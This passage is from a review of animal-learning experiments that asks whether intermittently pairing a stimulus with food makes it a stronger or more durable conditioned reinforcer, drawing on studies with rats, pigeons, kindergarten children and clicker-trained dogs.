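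Knott and Clayton gave one group stimulation after every tone, a second group stimulation after 50% of tones, and a control group no stimulation. According to Hallonquist, both stimulated groups significantly preferred the lever that produced the tone, and the preference was stronger in the 50% group. This is good evidence that intermittent pairing can improve a conditioned reinforcer, since neither an unfamiliar goal box nor a persistent running habit can explain the result. It is weaker evidence about durability, despite the paper's title, because Hallonquist gives no figures for how the preference changed during the test, and a stimulus that was stronger from the start could produce the same result.

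The result may also depend on where the electrode is. Stein stimulated the septal area, near the front of the brain, as did Knott and Clayton. Two attempts with electrodes in the hypothalamus, which is lower in the brain, did not produce a conditioned reinforcer. Seward, Uyeda and Olds (1959) found that rats pressed more after training than before it, but could not show that the stimulus had acquired any value of its own. Mogenson (1965) used a procedure like Stein's but could not repeat his result. He suggested that hypothalamic stimulation interfered with learning the link between the stimulus and the reward.

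Hallonquist thought the procedure was at fault. In most experiments with brain stimulation, the current arrives as soon as the rat presses the lever, so a signal adds little. In his own experiments, pressing one lever brought out a second lever, and pressing that one delivered the stimulation. With this extra step, a stimulus that signalled the second lever could keep rats pressing the first one in extinction, even with electrodes in the hypothalamus. He did not use this procedure to compare groups with different rates of pairing; in his first experiment, the groups differed in whether the signal was a sound or a light.

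### How often the stimulus comes during the test

In Fox and King's experiment, the rats with 10% pairing did better when fewer of their presses sounded the buzzer. An experiment with pigeons suggests that a thin test schedule can have a large effect even after continuous reward.

Stevenson (1962), in *The effect of two schedules of primary and conditioned reinforcement*, trained 23 pigeons to peck a key for food. Eleven got food for every peck and 12 got it for every tenth peck. Stevenson then stopped the food and gave some of the birds stimuli that might have become conditioned reinforcers. Some got these stimuli on their schedule from training, some got them on the other schedule, and the rest got none.

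The birds that stood out had got food for every peck in training and the stimuli for every tenth peck in the test. Each of them pecked more than any bird that had the same training but got the stimuli for every peck. If Stevenson divided the 11 birds as evenly as possible, each of these subgroups had three or four. Chance alone would put all the birds in a given subgroup ahead of all those in the other in one comparison out of 70 if both had four birds, or one out of 35 if one had three and the other four. The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, but so few birds cannot give a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

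These birds also pecked more than every bird that got no stimuli, including those that had been trained with food for every tenth peck. The partial reinforcement extinction effect should have made the birds trained on the leaner food schedule more persistent, but the thin schedule of stimuli evidently had a larger effect.

In the abstract, Stevenson doesn't mention a general advantage for birds trained on the leaner schedule, and such an advantage wouldn't settle the question about pairing. Stevenson describes the test stimuli as coming "on the same schedule as in training" or on the other schedule, which implies that they had accompanied the food in training. If so, the pairing was continuous for both groups, and the training schedules differed only in how often pecking produced food, as in Armus and Garlich's experiment.

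The pigeon results are hard to reconcile with the 1953 experiment by Dinsmoor and colleagues, in which the delivery schedule made no difference. They fit the idea that an animal gives up after a certain number of unrewarded stimuli. If so, the thin schedule prolonged the pecking without making the stimulus itself more durable.

Kelleher (1961), in *Schedules of conditioned reinforcement during experimental extinction*, also examined how presenting a stimulus changes behaviour after food stops. If the stimulus is a conditioned reinforcer, presenting it during extinction should alter the usual decline in responding. Kelleher traced this method to a 1938 experiment by Skinner. Interpreting such a change requires knowing what an ordinary stimulus would do on the same schedule.

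*The effects of a novel stimulus change on responding in extinction* describes a test of this with four pigeons that had learned to peck 100 times for each delivery of food. In extinction, every hundredth peck produced a stimulus change that had never accompanied food. Two of the pigeons had this change in all four of their extinction sessions. The other two had three sessions with it and three without, with at least five retraining sessions between extinction sessions. When the stimulus change occurred, a larger share of the birds' pauses came just after they completed 100 pecks.

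The stimulus had never been paired with food, yet it affected when the pigeons paused. An experimenter who tested only a stimulus that had been paired with food might have mistaken this pattern for conditioned reinforcement. The experiment concerned the timing of pauses, not the total number of pecks, so it does not account for Stevenson's result. It does mean that a full comparison of intermittent and continuous pairing needs a control group that receives an unpaired stimulus on the same schedule during the test.

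The table classifies each study by the pairing of the stimulus itself, not by how often the animals' responses were rewarded.

| Study | Pairing of the stimulus in the groups compared | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saltzman (1949), same box on every run | Intermittent (60%) and continuous | About 15 choices in a U-maze | Both groups preferred the old box; no reported advantage for intermittent pairing |
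| Saltzman (1949), separate box on unrewarded runs | Continuous, with 60% of runs rewarded, against both groups above | The same | Greatest preference when the food box always held food |
| D'Amato, Lachman and Kivy (1958) | Intermittent (50%) and continuous | 30 choices between the old box and a new one | Greater preference after intermittent pairing in the last 15 trials |
| Klein (1959) | Intermittent (20% to 90%) and continuous | 20 choices between the old box and a new one | Greatest preference at the lower percentages |
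| Boyle (1961) | Intermittent and continuous | Choices in a U-maze | Same result as D'Amato and colleagues |
| Fox and King (1961) | Intermittent (10%) and continuous | Bar pressing, with the buzzer after 0%, 10% or 100% of presses | Strongest effect with 10% pairing and 10% delivery |
| Knott and Clayton | Intermittent (50%) and continuous | Choice between levers, one producing the tone | Stronger preference after intermittent pairing |
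| McGuigan and Crockett (1958) | Continuous in both groups; some runs or all runs rewarded | Preference for the food box | Stronger preference when only some runs were rewarded |
| Armus and Garlich (1961) | Continuous in both groups; 20% or 100% of presses rewarded | Choice between levers, one producing the sound and light | Stronger preference with 20% reward |
| Stevenson | Apparently continuous in both groups; every peck or every tenth peck rewarded | Key pecking, with stimuli at every peck, every tenth peck or never | After food for every peck, more pecking with stimuli at every tenth peck than at every peck |

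## Do children and dogs show the same effect?

In most of the rat experiments, conditioned reinforcers lasted longer after intermittent pairing, but the cause may have been uncertain reward for responding rather than uncertain pairing. Fort varied both in a single experiment with children. For dog trainers, the practical question is whether food has to follow every click of a clicker.

### Sweets, lights and a second charm

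Fort tested 112 kindergarten children in Northampton, Massachusetts, in seven groups of 16. Their average age was five years and eight months. Each child sat in front of a box with three buttons, three small windows and a tray. During training, Fort covered everything but the middle button, its window and the tray. A press could light the window for one second, and a chocolate sweet might then drop into the tray. The light that came with sweets was red for half of each group and green for the other half.

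Each child trained until the light had been paired with a sweet 15 times. An unrewarded press produced the second colour in one version of differential training and nothing in the other.

For the test, she stopped the sweets, covered the middle button and uncovered the top and bottom ones, which had never produced sweets. Pressing one turned on the coloured light that had come with sweets, and pressing the other turned on the other colour. The children could press either button for up to ten minutes.

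The last column of the table gives the average number of presses for the paired light minus the average number for the other light.

| Training | Presses in training | Times the child saw the paired light | Other light in the test | Preference for the paired light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 15 | 15 | New | −34.37 |
| Nondifferential, 60% | 25 | 25 | New | −4.25 |
| Nondifferential, 20% | 75 | 75 | New | 63.63 |
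| Differential with a second light, 60% | 25 | 15 | Seen without sweets | 62.81 |
| Differential with a second light, 20% | 75 | 15 | Seen without sweets | 30.00 |
| Differential with no second light, 60% | 25 | 15 | New | 14.56 |
| Differential with no second light, 20% | 75 | 15 | New | 13.06 |

In the top three rows, the children preferred the new light after continuous pairing, had almost no preference at 60%, and strongly preferred the paired light at 20%. Klein's rats had shown a similar pattern with goal boxes. This seems to strongly support intermittent pairing, but the children who saw a second light at the 60% rate preferred the paired light almost as strongly, even though a sweet had followed it every time.

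### How much of the pattern is chance?

Across the six groups with partial reward, the children pressed about 30 times more for the paired light than for the other one. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 2.5% of the time, so pairing a light with sweets probably made it rewarding.

The differences between these groups are much less certain. Fort used an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation among children within them. The ratio of the two, F, is close to 1 when the groups differ only by chance. For the children's preference, F was 0.61 for the training procedure, 0.22 for the percentage of rewarded presses and 1.53 for the two in combination. The combination would have needed an F of about 3.1 to be significant. The pattern in the table is therefore only a trend, as Fort described it.

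The children differed too much from one another, with some pressing as few as five times and others more than 250. Her analysis implies that individual children's preferences had a standard deviation of about 118 presses, so the average for a group of 16 has a standard error of about 30. The 20% and 60% nondifferential groups differed by 68 presses, but the standard error of that difference is about 42.

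She analysed the continuous group separately, and its preference for the new light was not significant either. She did not test that group against the groups with intermittent pairing, but her figures allow a rough comparison. The 20% nondifferential group exceeded it by 98 presses, or about 2.7 standard errors. That would be fairly good evidence for a single comparison planned in advance, but these are the highest and lowest of seven groups, and such extremes can differ a good deal by luck. The 60% nondifferential group exceeded the continuous group by only 30 presses, which is less than one standard error.

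Even a real difference from the continuous group could be due to partial reward for pressing, which the differential groups also received. The preference, averaged over both percentages, was 29.7 presses after nondifferential training and 30.1 after differential training, so intermittent pairing had no overall advantage once reward for pressing was equal.

This average favours differential training somewhat, because half of those children, like Saltzman's rats, already knew that the alternative came without a reward. Excluding them leaves a comparison between nondifferential training and differential training with no second light. Intermittent pairing then produces 51 more presses at the 20% rate and 19 fewer at the 60% rate, and neither difference is distinguishable from chance. Greater exposure to the paired light could also explain part of the difference at the 20% rate.

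### Did the children's preference last?

Fort counted presses in two-minute blocks, so her data roughly measure durability as well as strength. The table shows the preference for the paired light in the two groups that preferred it most.

| Two-minute block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nondifferential, 20% (intermittent pairing) | 17.2 | 17.2 | 15.8 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| Differential with a second light, 60% (continuous pairing) | 8.7 | 11.6 | 14.5 | 13.9 | 14.1 |

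The totals for the two groups are almost identical, but after intermittent pairing the preference started high and fell by two-thirds within ten minutes, while after continuous pairing it grew at first and then held steady. If intermittent pairing made a conditioned reinforcer durable, one would expect the opposite.

General boredom does not explain the decline well, because it should have reduced presses on both buttons, and in the 20% nondifferential group, presses for the other light were about as frequent in the last two minutes as in the first two. But any child could stop early, and the gap would also have shrunk if some children who pressed mainly for the paired light had gone back to class. No change in preference over time was statistically significant, and Fort concluded that the children's preferences had stayed at about the same level throughout. Her experiment gives no sign that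 intermittent pairing slows the loss of value, though it could easily have missed a modest effect.

The instructions are another reason for caution. The experimenter told each child that playing with the "right" button would earn a second charm to keep, but did not say which button was right. A five-year-old could reasonably guess that it was the one with the light that used to bring sweets. The child would then be pressing to win a charm, using the light as a clue, whereas a rat in a lever test gets no such hint.

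The sweets were also a less consistent reward than food is for a hungry rat. The children were not hungry, and their liking for sweets varied. Several who had saved their sweets ate them during the test, when the primary reinforcer was supposed to be absent. Fort suggested that later experimenters let each child choose a reward, match the groups on how fast the children pressed beforehand, and hold the test in a separate session. She expected the last two changes together to give a better measure of persistence.

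### Does food have to follow every click?

A clicker is a handheld device that makes a sharp sound. The trainer clicks at the moment the dog does the right thing, then gives it food. The click can come faster than the food and reach a dog across a field. Most trainers recommend food after every click because they think the click will otherwise lose its meaning. Others sometimes skip the food because they think uncertainty makes a dog more attentive and more eager to work.

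Cimarelli, Schoesswender and colleagues (2020), in *Partial rewarding during clicker training does not improve naïve dogs’ learning speed*, compared the two practices in 30 pet dogs with no previous clicker training. They first clicked five times for behaviour each dog already knew, and gave food after every click. They then taught the dogs to put both front paws on a wooden board. Half of the dogs got a piece of sausage after every click, and the other half after 60% of clicks. The second group got larger pieces, so both groups ate about the same amount.

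Dogs that got food after 60% of clicks needed a median of 32.5 trials to learn the task, and the other dogs needed 39.5. The difference was not significant, and individual dogs took from 8 to 194 trials. Leaving out some of the food apparently had little effect on learning.

The experiment also tested the dogs' mood. The dogs first learned that a bowl in one place always held food and a bowl in another place never did. The experimenter then put the bowl somewhere in between and timed each dog's approach, on the theory that a dog in a worse mood expects less and comes more slowly. The dogs that got food after 60% of clicks took longer to reach a bowl in the middle. Cimarelli and colleagues took this as a sign of pessimism, but the groups did not differ significantly on the score adjusted for each dog's running speed. The evidence that missing food upset the dogs is therefore rather weak.

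The dogs kept getting food throughout the clicker training, so neither measure shows how long the click would have kept working without it. The pairing was also only mildly intermittent. The dogs never heard two clicks in a row without food, whereas Fox and King's rats got food after only 10% of buzzes.

Partial reward did worse in a smaller experiment with two dogs. *Some detrimental effects of conditioned reinforcement on the maintenance of dog behavior*, a 2022 article whose abstract appears on the website Behaviorist Book Club, compared giving food after every click with giving it after only some clicks, switching each dog between the conditions. When some clicks came without food, the dogs performed the behaviour less accurately and more often refused to cooperate, and the behaviour's frequency and form changed. Cimarelli and colleagues describe a 2007 master's thesis by P. L. Wennmacher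 that also used two dogs and had a similar design and results. The thesis and the article probably report the same experiment, so they should not count as two pieces of evidence.

Kalafut, Lamancusa and Rosales-Ruiz's *Effects of Unconditioned and Conditioned Reinforcement Ratios on the Behavior of Dogs* provides some independent support. It cites work by Dunham and colleagues and work by Wennmacher. In both, the ratio of clicks to treats affected how often the behaviour occurred and what form it took.

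The 2022 article attributed the disruption to the click's role as a cue. A dog that has learned to collect its food at the click will presumably stop working to look for it, whether or not any food is there. This could help explain why the dogs' results differed from those of Knott and Clayton's rats, which did better after intermittent pairing but had nothing to collect. Both dogs were also still getting some food, so their performance shows the effect of omitting food during training, but not how long the click would remain reinforcing in extinction.

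### Clicks after the food has gone

Two experiments tested dogs in extinction. Smith and Davis (2008), in *Clicker training increases resistance to extinction but does not decrease training time*, taught 35 basenjis to touch a traffic cone with their noses. Some got a click and food for a correct touch, and others got food alone. The clicker did not shorten training, but it made the behaviour last longer in extinction.

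In *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs*, Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison. They trained 28 Labradors to find a box with a target smell and sit beside it. The reward was a ball, and half of the dogs always heard a click before getting it. In a final session of ten trials, no dog got the ball, but the dogs trained with clicks still heard one after each correct response.

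| Correct finds | With the ball | Without the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs trained with clicks | 94% | 98% |
| Dogs trained without clicks | 98% | 85% |

The dogs without clicks became less likely to respond as the session went on, but the dogs with clicks did not. Some of the difference may come from how the handlers treated the dogs. After a click, the handler called the dog away, but a dog in the other group could sit by the box for up to ten seconds while everyone ignored it. The click also made the session more like training, as in the older tests with rats.

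Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that continuous pairing produces a fragile reinforcer. The ball had followed every click in training, and the click then seemed to maintain the behaviour through ten trials without any decline. Lazarowski and colleagues had no group with intermittent pairing, but such a group could hardly have shown greater durability in so short a test, because the dogs with continuous pairing showed no decline. A fair comparison would have to continue until those dogs began to give up.

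Such a comparison would be useful in practice, because trainers already differ in how they reduce food. According to the 2018 review *Function matters*, dog trainers typically phase out the click once the dog knows the behaviour and then give food only some of the time. Zoo trainers keep the click and sometimes leave out the food, which amounts to intermittent pairing. The review predicted that intermittent schedules would make a click more rewarding, but said that how best to thin clicks and food had not been studied in animal training. The wider literature is also small. *What's in a Click?*, a systematic review of conditioned reinforcement in animal training, included 34 studies, only six of which were suitable for a combined statistical analysis.

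Praise and tokens are the nearest human equivalents of the click. A therapist could test them in the same way by letting one group of children exchange every token for a treat and another group exchange only some, then stopping the treats and measuring how long each group kept working for tokens. Studies that vary only how often a response earns a reward do not test the effect of pairing tokens with treats intermittently. For example, *Evaluating the Effects of Continuous vs. Partial Reinforcement on Extinction Performance* (Mohamed, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) compared high and low rates of reward for responding in five adults.

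They were partly reacting to the fact that people in recent laboratory experiments have often kept responding after the rewards stopped, a problem that would affect a token study too. The children in Fort's continuous group did much the same, making about 27 presses across both buttons in the first two minutes without sweets and about 27 in the last two.

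## Is an intermittently paired stimulus stronger, or only slower to fade?

Extinction tests mix strength with durability, because the stimulus loses value during the test. Experiments in which the food keeps coming can measure strength alone. These experiments, mostly with pigeons, suggest that intermittent pairing makes a stimulus weaker, even if also more durable.

### Choosing while the food keeps coming

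The usual procedure is called concurrent chains. A pigeon faces two white keys. Pecking the left key occasionally turns it green, and pecking the right key occasionally turns it red. Further pecks on the coloured key occasionally produce food. Then both keys turn white and the pigeon can choose again. The white stage is the initial link of each chain, and the coloured stage is the terminal link.

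Pecks on a white key produce only a colour, never food directly, so each white key's share of pecks measures how well its colour reinforces pecking. Both colours are still paired with food, so the measurement can go on for weeks.

Herrnstein (1964), in *Secondary Reinforcement and Rate of Primary Reinforcement*, used this procedure with four pigeons. Each bird divided its pecks between the white keys in the same proportion as the rates of food during the two colours. If B is the number of pecks on a white key and R is the rate of food during its colour, then

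B(left) / [B(left) + B(right)] = R(left) / [R(left) + R(right)]

For example, if food comes four times a minute during green and twice a minute during red, the pigeon should give two-thirds of its pecks to the key that turns green.

Later data fit Herrnstein's rule only roughly. In *Choice and percentage reinforcement in pigeons* (Moore, 1976), three pigeons chose between a colour with food every 15 seconds on average and a colour with food every 30 seconds. The rule predicts that the 30-second colour should get a third of the pecks. Two birds gave it between 22% and 40%, with an average of 31%. The third bird, whose food came at fixed rather than variable intervals, gave it only 8% or 9%. All three preferred the 15-second colour, but the size of the preference evidently depends on whether the intervals are fixed or variable.

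The rate of food is not the only thing that matters, either. Fantino and Herrnstein (1968), in *Secondary reinforcement and number of primary reinforcements*, kept the rate equal in the two terminal links but gave the pigeons more food in one than in the other, so the stimulus with more food also lasted longer. Each white key had a separate variable-interval schedule, on which the first peck after an unpredictable wait, averaging one minute, produced that key's stimulus. The pigeons pecked more for the stimulus that came with more food, though not in proportion to the number of food deliveries.

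### How much is a half-paired stimulus worth?

These results imply that intermittent pairing should make a stimulus weaker. If a ten-second tone always ends with food, there are six food deliveries per minute of tone. The rate falls to three per minute if only 50% of the tones end with food, and to 0.6 if 10% do. Under Herrnstein's rule, the 50% tone would get a third of the pecks in a choice against the tone that always ends with food, and the 10% tone would get about 9%.

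This applies the rule beyond what Herrnstein tested, because he varied how fast food came during a stimulus, not the chance that the stimulus would end without food. An experiment by Kendall (1974), which Moore describes, comes closer to a direct test. Pecks on one key led to a delay that always ended with food. Pecks on the other key led to an equally long delay that ended with either food or a time-out, a period in which the pigeon could not earn anything. When the stimuli during the delay did not signal the outcome, the pigeons preferred the key that always led to food. The intermittently paired stimulus on the other key therefore seems to have been the weaker reinforcer.

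Kendall also ran a condition in which one stimulus appeared before food and a different one before a time-out. The pigeons then preferred the key that led to food only half the time, which suggests that they had not chosen the other key earlier simply because it gave twice as much food. The stimulus that signalled food on the half-time key was continuously paired, because it never appeared before a time-out. The two conditions differ in the same way as nondifferential and differential training, and the pigeons' choices are consistent with those of Saltzman's rats, which preferred the goal box that had always held food.

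An animal giving up half its food for a reliable signal is odd, but several other experiments show something similar. In one that Moore describes, pigeons could peck a key to find out whether a trial would end with food, although pecking did not change the outcome. They pecked faster when food came on 25% of trials than when it came on 50%, 75% or all of them. *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* builds on work by Smith and Zentall and proposes as an explanation that the signal's value determines the choice, while its frequency hardly matters. Making the food signal rarer did little to reduce starlings' preference for the key that led to it.

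A rare stimulus can therefore be a strong reinforcer if food reliably follows it, but that is no argument for intermittent pairing.

Moore's own results support this distinction. He made food unavailable in some terminal links, equally often on both keys. In one version, a separate colour marked the links without food. When food was available in only 15% of links, the pigeons' preference for the 15-second colour nearly disappeared, and on average they gave the 30-second key 48%, 45% and 39% of their pecks. In the other version, the same colour appeared whether or not food was available, so the pairing was intermittent. When both white keys changed colour equally often, the pigeons favoured the 15-second colour in eight of nine comparisons, so intermittent pairing did not stop them from ranking the colours by their rates of food.

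It is less clear that the missed pairings themselves weaken the stimulus. In a doctoral thesis, vom Saal (1969) gave birds choice tests between two coloured keys. They pecked faster at the colour during which they had received more food per unit of time. The proportion of trials that ended with food had only weak effects. On that evidence, a five-second tone with food after half of its presentations might be about as strong as a ten-second tone with food after all of them, because both give six foods per minute of tone. However, the tests measured pecking at a stimulus that was already present, not how hard the birds would work to produce it.

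### Why do rats approach an uncertain cue more?

A different line of research seems to show that uncertainty makes a stimulus more powerful. It uses autoshaping, a procedure in which a metal lever slides into the cage for a few seconds and food then drops into a dish, whatever the rat does. Some rats still go to the lever and sniff, press or bite it (sign-tracking), while others wait at the dish (goal-tracking).

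Rats tend to sign-track more when food follows the lever only some of the time, according to Fuentes Verdugo (2021), who cites a 2013 paper by Anselme, Robinson and Berridge among others. The review *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) reports the same effect in several species, typically when food follows a random half of the cues. Rats that sign-track also release more dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation and learning, when food is uncertain during training.

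Robinson, Anselme and colleagues (2014), in *Initial uncertainty in Pavlovian reward prediction persistently elevates incentive salience*, found that early uncertainty affected how attractive a cue was even after the uncertainty ended, and led rats to approach cues they would normally leave alone. Heck and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats went through periods of high, moderate and low uncertainty in different orders. The rats that began with high uncertainty kept responding more vigorously later, regardless of their most recent training.

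Part of the interest comes from gambling. A slot machine's lights and sounds often come without a win, so they are poor predictors of money. Research from Mike Robinson's laboratory, which Drake (2019) describes in *Paper by Robinson, Alumni Published in Behavioural Brain Research*, started from the suggestion that this uncertainty makes these cues more attractive.

But animals given a choice almost never prefer uncertain rewards to certain ones, according to Heck and colleagues. Kendall's pigeons did, but only when a signal indicated the outcome soon after they chose. Heck and colleagues therefore suggest that uncertainty may be more like a difficulty that increases effort than an added attraction, so a rat might bite an unreliable lever more without valuing it more.

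One of the experiments in their review supports this view. Pigeons trained with uncertain food pecked a cue far more than pigeons trained with predictable food, and they still pecked more when a new stimulus replaced the cue. The new stimulus had never been paired with food, so the extra pecking could not have come from value it had acquired that way. Uncertainty seems to have made the birds more vigorous in general, or at least towards anything that took the cue's place.

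Not every experiment finds more approach to an uncertain cue. In *The habenula governs the attribution of incentive salience to reward predictive cues*, rats saw one cue that was always followed by food and another that was followed by food 33% of the time. Rats with intact brains approached both cues equally often in the first three sessions, but came to approach the reliable cue more over the next six. These rats could compare the two cues, whereas most of the experiments with the opposite result compared separate groups. A rat that has only experienced an unreliable cue may approach it vigorously, but still prefer a reliable cue when it has both.

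Approaching a cue is also different from working to produce it. The rats in Knott and Clayton's experiment, for example, pressed for a tone and had nothing to approach. *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits* reports a test of both behaviors in about 1,500 rats. After autoshaping, the rats could poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear. The lever reinforced nose-poking in all types of rat, but more strongly in sign-trackers than in the others. Attraction to the lever and its reinforcing power are therefore somewhat correlated across individual rats. This does not show that training with uncertain food, by making a rat approach the lever more, also makes the rat work harder for it.

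Heck and colleagues describe many measurements of approach, but no experiment in which uncertain and certain cues competed as reinforcers for a new response. *Occasion setters attain incentive motivational value* comes fairly close. It used 50 male rats and a cue that brought reward only after another cue, then tested whether the rats would work for the cues, separately or together. But a rat that noticed the first cue could tell whether the second would bring reward, so the design has more to do with context than with uncertainty.

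### Does a persistent rat still care about the food?

A rat that presses a lever 500 times without getting food during extinction may be pressing out of habit, regardless of the reward, or because it still expects food and wants it. To find out which, experimenters make the food unappealing and see whether the rat presses less.

Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, trained 23 rats with two levers and two stimuli made of sound and light. Each stimulus lasted two minutes and signalled which lever could earn sugar pellets. For the first three sessions, the correct lever could earn pellets during every presentation of both stimuli. For the next three, it could still earn them during every presentation of one stimulus, but during only half the presentations of the other.

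The experimenters then gave the rats sugar pellets in another cage on three days. After each meal, they injected half the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill, and the other half with harmless salt water. The rats that had been ill largely stopped eating the pellets. Finally, all the rats went back to the levers for a test without pellets.

The rats that now disliked the pellets did not press significantly less than the others during the stimulus that had always been paired with food, but they pressed the correct lever significantly less during the one that had been paired with food only half the time (p = 0.01). Uncertain reward had evidently left the rats sensitive to the food's value. Turner and Balleine report that Thrailkill and colleagues had found the same difference between separate groups of rats that each had only one lever.

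In an earlier part of the same study, twenty rats learned with two stimuli that always signalled reward, and their pressing was insensitive to whether they still liked the pellets. In a test with eight stimulus presentations and no pellets, their pressing fell after the first presentation and then stayed level for the other seven. Consistent reward here produced pressing that was both insensitive to the pellets' value and fairly persistent. Turner and Balleine point out that a comparison with goal-directed rats would be needed to tell whether the insensitivity caused the persistence.

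The study has some limits as evidence about uncertainty. The rats had only three sessions with the stimulus that was rewarded half the time, and the change itself may have made them attend to the food again. Turner and Balleine cite earlier work in which changing the size of the reward or its schedule was enough to have this effect. They also analysed the effect of the illness separately for each stimulus, which is weaker evidence of a difference than comparing the two effects directly.

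The stimuli in this experiment were not conditioned reinforcers, either. They signaled when pressing would produce food, but the rats did not press to produce the stimuli. The results are therefore relevant to what persistence means, but they don't show how durable a half-paired tone would be. A rat trained with uncertain food may press for a long time in extinction because it is slow to conclude that the food has stopped, but press less as soon as it no longer likes the food.

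Sign-tracking, by contrast, may persist after the reward loses value. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports this result, and Heck and colleagues also describe sign-trackers that keep approaching a lever after its reward has become less palatable. Uncertainty could therefore make lever pressing more sensitive to the value of the food while encouraging a kind of approach that is less sensitive to it. To find out whether a rat works for a tone out of habit, an experimenter has to test that response directly.

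### Two curves that cross

Intermittent pairing can make a stimulus both weaker and more durable. In an invented example, two groups of rats press a lever for a tone after the food has stopped. Food had followed every tone for one group and half of the tones for the other. The half-paired tone starts half as strong, as Herrnstein's rule would suggest, but loses only 20% of its strength in each ten-minute block, while the always-paired tone loses 50%.

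| Ten-minute block without food | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses for the always-paired tone | 60 | 30 | 15 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Presses for the half-paired tone | 30 | 24 | 19.2 | 15.4 | 12.3 | 9.8 |
| Half-paired tone's share of the two | 33% | 44% | 56% | 67% | 77% | 84% |

The curves cross between the second and third blocks. In general, if presses for the two tones start at S₁ and S₂ in the first block and are multiplied by r₁ and r₂, respectively, in each later block, the curves cross at block 1 + ln(S₁/S₂) / ln(r₂/r₁). Here that is 1 + ln 2 / ln 1.6, or about 2.5.

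Curves like these could produce a difference late in testing like the one D'Amato and colleagues found, although they reported no early advantage for continuous pairing. But a late advantage alone would not show that the curves had crossed, since the half-paired tone might have been stronger from the start. Behavioural momentum theory makes a third prediction, that the stimulus with the richer history of food should be more durable.

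To tell these apart, an experimenter would first measure the strength of both tones while food was still coming, using either concurrent chains or the method Mazur used in *Conditioned reinforcement and choice with delayed and uncertain primary reinforcers*. One key always led to food after a delay, and Mazur adjusted the delay until pigeons chose that key and another equally often. A longer delay at that point meant that the other key was worth less to the pigeons.

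The experimenter would then stop the food and count presses in each block, giving both groups the same number of tones so that neither got more extinction. The experimenter could also use vom Saal's result to make the two tones equally strong at the start, by shortening the half-paired tone. A difference in the later blocks would then be much easier to interpret.

A third group, for which the tone had never come with food, would show how much the rats press regardless of pairing. Without that baseline, ordinary restlessness can make a weak stimulus look durable. Suppose that the pressing due to each tone halves from one block to the next, from 60 presses to 30 for the always-paired tone and from 30 to 15 for the half-paired tone, but that every rat also makes 10 presses per block that don't depend on the tone. The total then falls from 70 to 40 for the always-paired tone, a loss of 43%, and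 from 40 to 25 for the half-paired tone, a loss of 38%. The half-paired tone appears to fade more slowly only because those 10 presses are a larger share of its total.

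## Does the expectation of food itself fade more slowly after partial reinforcement?

The usual view is that a tone becomes a conditioned reinforcer because the rat learns that the tone predicts food. This is classical conditioning, also called Pavlovian learning. If the rat soon stops expecting food after the tone, the tone should soon stop being worth a lever press. The analogy with partially rewarded responses therefore works only if expectations also last longer when food has followed the signal only some of the time. (For a signal, partial reinforcement and intermittent pairing are the same thing.)

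Nobody can observe an expectation directly, so experimenters measure what the signal makes the animal do, such as salivate or peck. In many of these experiments, the response lasts longer after intermittent pairing. But the effect is less reliable than it is for rewarded responses, and it often depends on how experimenters measure persistence.

### Salivating dogs and frightened rats

Salivation is probably the most direct sign that a dog expects food. Hilton describes an experiment by Wagner, Siegel, Thomas and Ellison (1964) in which food followed a tone on every trial for some dogs and on half the trials for others. The dogs with continuous pairing salivated more at the end of training. In extinction, they also salivated more on the first trial of each day, but during the day they tended to drop to the other dogs' level. Continuous pairing therefore produced a stronger expectation of food,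 but one that faded more within each day of extinction.

Fitzgerald (1963) found something similar when he used acid to make dogs salivate. The signal came with acid on 100%, 50% or 25% of trials. In extinction, the 100% group lost a larger share of its original response, but the other groups never salivated more than the 100% group did. The 100% group had also received two to four times as many pairings, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

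The effect of intermittent pairing can depend on the number of pairings. In 1966, Fitzgerald measured how much a signal for shock raised animals' heart rates. Intermittent pairing had no effect on extinction when every animal had 12 trials, which gave those with 50% pairing only six shocks. But when those with 50% pairing had 24 trials, and so the same 12 shocks as the others, the signal raised their heart rates more than the others' throughout extinction, and the gap widened. Some of these animals had struggled late in training, which raises the heart rate by itself, although they rarely struggled in extinction.

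Hilton's own experiments used fear. Rats learned to press a bar for food, and a signal came before an electric shock. A frightened rat stops pressing, so the drop in pressing during the signal measures how strongly the rat expects the shock. The signal kept reducing the rats' pressing for longer after intermittent pairing than after continuous pairing.

The effect appeared whether or not the rats could press the bar while they were learning about the shock. A rat without a bar cannot learn anything about pressing during the signal, so it was probably the fear itself that lasted longer, not a habit of holding back from the bar.

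The order of the trials also mattered. A long run of signals without shock increased the effect if it came early in intermittent training, but a similar run in otherwise continuous training did not. Extra trials before the intermittent training, all with shock, eliminated the effect.

If food works the same way, the early reliable pairings in Zimmerman's method of gradually making the water scarcer might have cancelled the benefit of the later unreliable ones. But Zimmerman reduced the pairing to 10%, and fear of a shock may not follow the same rules as expectation of water. Reliable pairings seem to do less harm when they come last. When Fitzgerald, Vardaris and Teyler (1966) added a period of continuous pairing after intermittent pairing, the heart-rate effect shrank very little, though it then fell just short of statistical significance.

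### Pigeons, quail and missing food

Most later experiments used autoshaping with birds. The signal was a lighted key, which the birds soon pecked although they didn't have to.

In 1980, Gibbon and colleagues trained a separate group of pigeons on each combination of five probabilities of food, from 0.1 to 1.0, and five intervals between trials. In extinction, the pigeons with intermittent pairing pecked more than those with continuous pairing over the same number of trials. But there was no difference between them after the same number of missed food deliveries.

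They reasoned that a bird trained with food on half the trials expects half a delivery on each trial. If p is the probability of food in training, the bird has missed n × p expected deliveries after n trials without food. Suppose pigeons stop pecking after missing 30 expected deliveries. They would stop after 30 trials if food had always followed the light, after 60 if it had followed half the time, and after 300 if it had followed 10% of the time.

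The effect still matters for conditioned reinforcers. If the rule held for a tone, a rat could hear ten times as many tones before giving up after 10% pairing as after 100% pairing. The rule would then explain why the tone stays effective for longer and predict the size of the difference.

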